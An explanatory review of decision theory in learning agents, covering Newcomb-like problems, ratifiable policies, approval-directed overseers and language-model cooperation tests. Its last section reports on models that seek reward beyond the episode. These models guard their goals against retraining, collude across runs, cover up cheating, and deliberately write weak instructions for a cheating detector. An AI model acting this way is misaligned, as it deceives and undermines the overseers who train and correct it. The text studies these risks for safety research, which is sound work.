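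Swapping also failed in a simulated news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. In the simulation, showing readers an article increases their interest in that topic, and how much they like it affects how often they return. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the readership faster and shifted readers' interests further. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, it caused more change than ordinary training only above 60% accuracy, so weaker recommenders didn't seem to exploit the effect. Moving the recommenders between copies of the service hardly reduced these changes. Krueger and colleagues think swapping is unsuitable here because the copies develop different readerships, and each then needs different recommendations.

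### Where value-based learning can settle

Q-learning is a value-based method, meaning it estimates the value of each action and mostly chooses the one with the highest estimate. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, examines which policies such methods can converge to when rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. In the paper's example of a self-driving car, driving carefully on a single day may prevent accidents with little downside. But if other drivers learn that this type of car is always careful, they may cut in front of it more often.

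They prove that if a value-based learner's policy converges, meaning that it settles down in the long run, it converges to a ratifiable one. Every action it then takes must be best, given that it follows that policy. The proof makes two assumptions:

- In the long run, the learner almost always takes an action whose estimated value is highest or very close to it.
- If its policy converges, its estimates converge to the true values of the actions under that policy.

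The learner can't settle on a policy that includes an inferior action, because its estimates would eventually show that another action was better, and it would switch.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box is worth 5 and the opaque box may contain 10. The predictor knows the agent's policy and fills the opaque box with probability x, which is also the probability that the agent takes one box. Taking one box is then worth 10x and taking both is worth 5 + 10x. Whatever the policy, taking both is better by 5, so always taking both is the only ratifiable policy. The average reward for a policy is

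x × 10x + (1 − x) × (5 + 10x) = 5 + 5x

The agent's average reward is highest when it always takes one box and earns 10. If a value-based learner that meets these conditions converges, it always takes both boxes and earns 5, the lowest average of any policy.

The same proof covers an agent that plays a symmetric game against an opponent using the agent's own policy. In that case, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to follow it, meaning that neither could do better by changing strategy alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, the only such policy is to always defect. In the sealed gift game, if all the agents give at a steady rate g, giving is worth 10g and taking is worth 1 + 10g, so a value-based learner that counts only today's units can settle only on taking. It ends up acting as a CDT agent with the same goal would, although nobody programmed it to follow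 CDT.

Some games have several ratifiable policies. Suppose two players earn 2 each if both choose a, 1 each if both choose b, and nothing if they choose differently. Always choosing a, always choosing b, and choosing a with probability 1/3 are all ratifiable, so a learner could settle on always choosing b, even though both players would earn more if they always chose a.

The theorem covers learners that stop exploring in the long run and settle on a policy, so the cooperative Q-learning agents don't contradict it. They kept exploring at random one time in ten, and their preferences could keep changing because the two estimates stayed so close.

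Sometimes a learner can't settle on a policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death predicts an agent's policy and waits in Damascus or Aleppo accordingly. Whichever city the agent usually chooses, the other is safer. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, but a learner that nearly always takes the action it currently ranks higher can't do this, so it keeps switching which city it favors. Bell and colleagues found similar swings in a version of rock-paper-scissors where the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning, though they couldn't prove that the learners would never settle.

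A learner that stops trying both boxes too early may never discover that taking both would earn more, and could take one box indefinitely. Bell and colleagues call such a policy weakly ratifiable, since the actions it uses are equally good. So how much the agent explores can determine whether it appears to follow CDT. Their theorem doesn't cover policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE, which developers use to train language models.

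### Learning about whole policies

A learner can avoid this problem if it estimates the value of whole policies instead of single actions. Earlier studies that Bell and colleagues cite found that such learners usually settle on the policy with the highest evidential expected utility, which in Newcomb's problem means taking one box.

In the workshop paper *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that compares policies in this way. Infra-Bayesianism is an approach to uncertainty for agents that can't represent the whole world in their models. When such an agent has no basis for assigning probabilities to several models, it keeps them all and chooses the policy whose worst result across them is best.

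In its version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box may hold $10. A predictor with accuracy α reads the agent's policy. Always taking one box is worth 10α, and always taking both is worth

11 × (1 − α) + 1 × α = 11 − 10α

Taking one box is therefore better when α is above 0.55, which is again Lewis's threshold, (1 + r)/2, with r = 0.1. The agent switched at that point and earned the best possible average at every level of accuracy.

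Aryal and colleagues, though, gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it only had to calculate which policy was best and didn't learn to take one box. It succeeded because it compared policies by the predictions they would lead to, and any agent that made the same calculation would have chosen the same way.

In a separate experiment, agents did learn, but there was no predictor. They repeatedly chose between two options, and in "risky" worlds the option that usually gave the higher reward had a small chance of a loss of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky but an ordinary Bayesian agent started out believing that only 1% were, its median shortfall from the best policy was about 610, compared with about 10 for the infra-Bayesian agent. When only 1% of worlds were risky and the Bayesian agent had the right odds, the shortfall was about 40 for the infra-Bayesian agent and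 0.4 for the Bayesian agent. These experiments don't show whether an infra-Bayesian agent could discover from its rewards that someone was predicting its policy.

### When the overseer's theory decides

Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, asks how an agent behaves when its goal is a high score from an overseer. The overseer, which might be a person or a program, scores each act by estimating how much value the act produced. The overseer uses a decision theory to calculate the score and the agent uses its own to pursue a high one, so there are two decision theories to consider.

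Which of them matters depends on what the overseer observes. Suppose the agent faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 90% of the time. If the overseer counts the money afterwards, the score depends on what was in the boxes, and the agent's own theory determines its choice. If the overseer sees only the choice and has to estimate the money, the overseer's theory determines it:

| | Agent follows CDT | Agent follows EDT |
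|---|---|---|
| Overseer counts the money | Takes both boxes | Takes one box |
| Overseer sees only the choice and uses CDT | Takes both boxes | Takes both boxes |
| Overseer sees only the choice and uses EDT | Takes one box | Takes one box |

With the standard amounts, an overseer who uses EDT gives a score of 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both. The agent's choice causes the score, so even an agent that follows CDT takes one box.

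Once the agent has taken one box, an overseer who favours CDT agrees with a follower of EDT that it probably has a million dollars. But if she scores the agent by that estimate, she trains it to take one box, which she considers a mistake. To train it to take both boxes, she has to score it by a calculation that she knows is a worse estimate of how much money it received.

The same applies to the sealed gift game. If the overseer opens the envelope and counts today's units, an agent that pursues only its score for the current episode gives or takes according to its own decision theory. If the overseer instead sees only whether the agent gave, and thinks yesterday's agent matched today's with probability 0.6, an overseer using EDT awards 6 for giving and 5 for taking, so the agent gives under either theory.

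Oesterheld concludes that designers who want to leave these judgements to the overseer should have the overseer score each act before seeing its results. That makes the scores less accurate and may slow learning. If the overseer sees both the act and some of its results, designers need to consider both theories. His analysis covers single decisions by an agent that already has a model of the world, and it does not establish which decision theory real learning methods produce.

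### What a language model's answers can show

Researchers can ask a language model whether it would take one box or two in Newcomb's problem. But its training data probably includes many discussions of the problem, so it may be repeating an argument that it wouldn't use in any other setting. Its answers may also reflect the views of whoever graded them. A grader who reads only the answer is like an overseer who sees only the choice, so the model could learn to give the answer the grader prefers, regardless of which decision theory it would use to pursue other goals.

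A game against another model gives better evidence, because the model has to act. In the experiment by Kundu and colleagues, six of the nine language models went from always defecting to always cooperating as the stated similarity rose. This looks more like reasoning from correlation than concern for the other player alone, since an agent that wanted both players to do well would have a reason to cooperate at 0% similarity too.

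But the models were responding to a number in the instructions, sometimes even when that number was random, so they may have learned to associate similarity with cooperation regardless of what the similarity was evidence of. A model that responds to such a number might still fail to detect, during ordinary work, that it is dealing with another copy of itself.

The gift game suggests a way to separate a model's goal from its decision theory. An experimenter could run the sealed variant, open the envelope in some trials, and in others keep it sealed but tell the agent that today is the last day, so that its gift would reach nobody. If the agent thinks its choice is strongly correlated with the choices on earlier days, its behaviour should follow one of these patterns:

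| Agent | Sealed envelope | Open envelope | Sealed envelope, last day |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, episode-bound goal | Takes | Takes | Takes |
| CDT, beyond-episode goal | Gives | Gives | Takes |
| EDT, episode-bound goal | Gives | Takes | Gives |
| EDT, beyond-episode goal | Gives | Gives | Gives |

The test has limits. An updateless agent with an episode-bound goal might also give in all three conditions. A model could give because training made it generous in games, or take because it learned that defection is the textbook answer. The units would also have to be something the model pursues outside the test. Otherwise, its choices would show only how it plays a game described to it.

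### Reward in this episode or in all of them

A trained model might pursue reward outside a test. The 2026 argument mentioned earlier, that training tends to work against seeking reward outside the episode, involves two kinds of reward-seeking model. An on-episode reward seeker pursues only the reward that will reinforce its current actions. A beyond-episode reward seeker pursues reward for a wider "self", such as every run of a model with the same weights. The second kind is probably more dangerous, because its runs would have a reason to help one another take control and to hide their aims so that developers keep using the model.

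Models may begin reinforcement learning with an idea of themselves that covers all their runs. The text they learn from usually refers to an AI system by a single name, and developers often train a consistent character into every run. Researchers once asked a model they had trained to cheat for rewards to write instructions for a program that detects such cheating. The model deliberately wrote weak instructions, even though nobody would use the program in that episode. This is weak evidence, since the researchers had trained the model to cheat.

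Training works against a beyond-episode goal if the goal makes the model give up reward in the current episode. Suppose developers reward a model in one episode for honestly reporting how it behaved in an earlier one. If it covers up cheating so that its other runs can keep cheating, it loses reward for the report. When several runs work on the same code and each earns reward for its own part, a run that stops to help another may also lose reward. If episodes never interact in these ways, training may do little to discourage the goal.

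Strong training pressure might make the model want reward only in the current episode, but the model might instead keep its beyond-episode goal and act as if it didn't have it. This second result is called goal-guarding. A goal-guarding model accepts less reward for its other runs now so that training doesn't change its goal and it can pursue more reward for them later.

There are three reasons to expect the goal to change instead. The two goals are so similar that a small change in the model's idea of itself could turn one into the other. Opportunities to help other runs also come up often during training, so a beyond-episode reward seeker is likely to act on its goal and lose reward for it. A model whose goal is to make paperclips is less likely to lose reward this way, because it has little chance of making any during training. Training may also remove the beyond-episode goal before the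 model can protect it.

However, a goal-guarding model tries to pass developers' tests, while an on-episode reward seeker doesn't care whether anyone uses it afterwards. Developers who keep whichever models pass could therefore select for goal-guarding. That would be another outer layer of selection, like the one that led to cooperation in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Carlsmith expects this selection to be much weaker than the pressure from training. Goals could also change after training, for example if one run leaves notes that influence later runs.

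The argument's authors give these tentative credences for reward-seeking models in the near future:

| Kind of reward seeker | Credence |
|---|---|
| Wants reward in the current episode only | 55% |
| Wants reward across episodes and guards that goal | 25% |
| Wants reward across episodes and doesn't guard that goal | 20% |

They favour the current episode mainly because they doubt near-future models will be good at goal-guarding, think a model's idea of itself is easy to change, and expect some episodes to interact during training. They also mention that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes expresses concern about a conversation ending, which suggests that it partly identifies with that single run.

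These figures are subjective estimates, and they apply only if a model seeks reward. They are also about the model's goal, not its decision theory. An on-episode reward seeker that follows EDT might still cooperate with its other runs, so the 55% isn't the probability that a model's runs won't cooperate.

One proposal is to study which idea of "self" is stronger in models before reinforcement learning. Another is to study whether a model that loses reward by pursuing a goal in a particular way tends to change the goal or only the way it pursues it. Behaviour in training may not show whether a model has a beyond-episode goal, since a model that guards such a goal well would earn the same rewards as one that cares only about the current episode.
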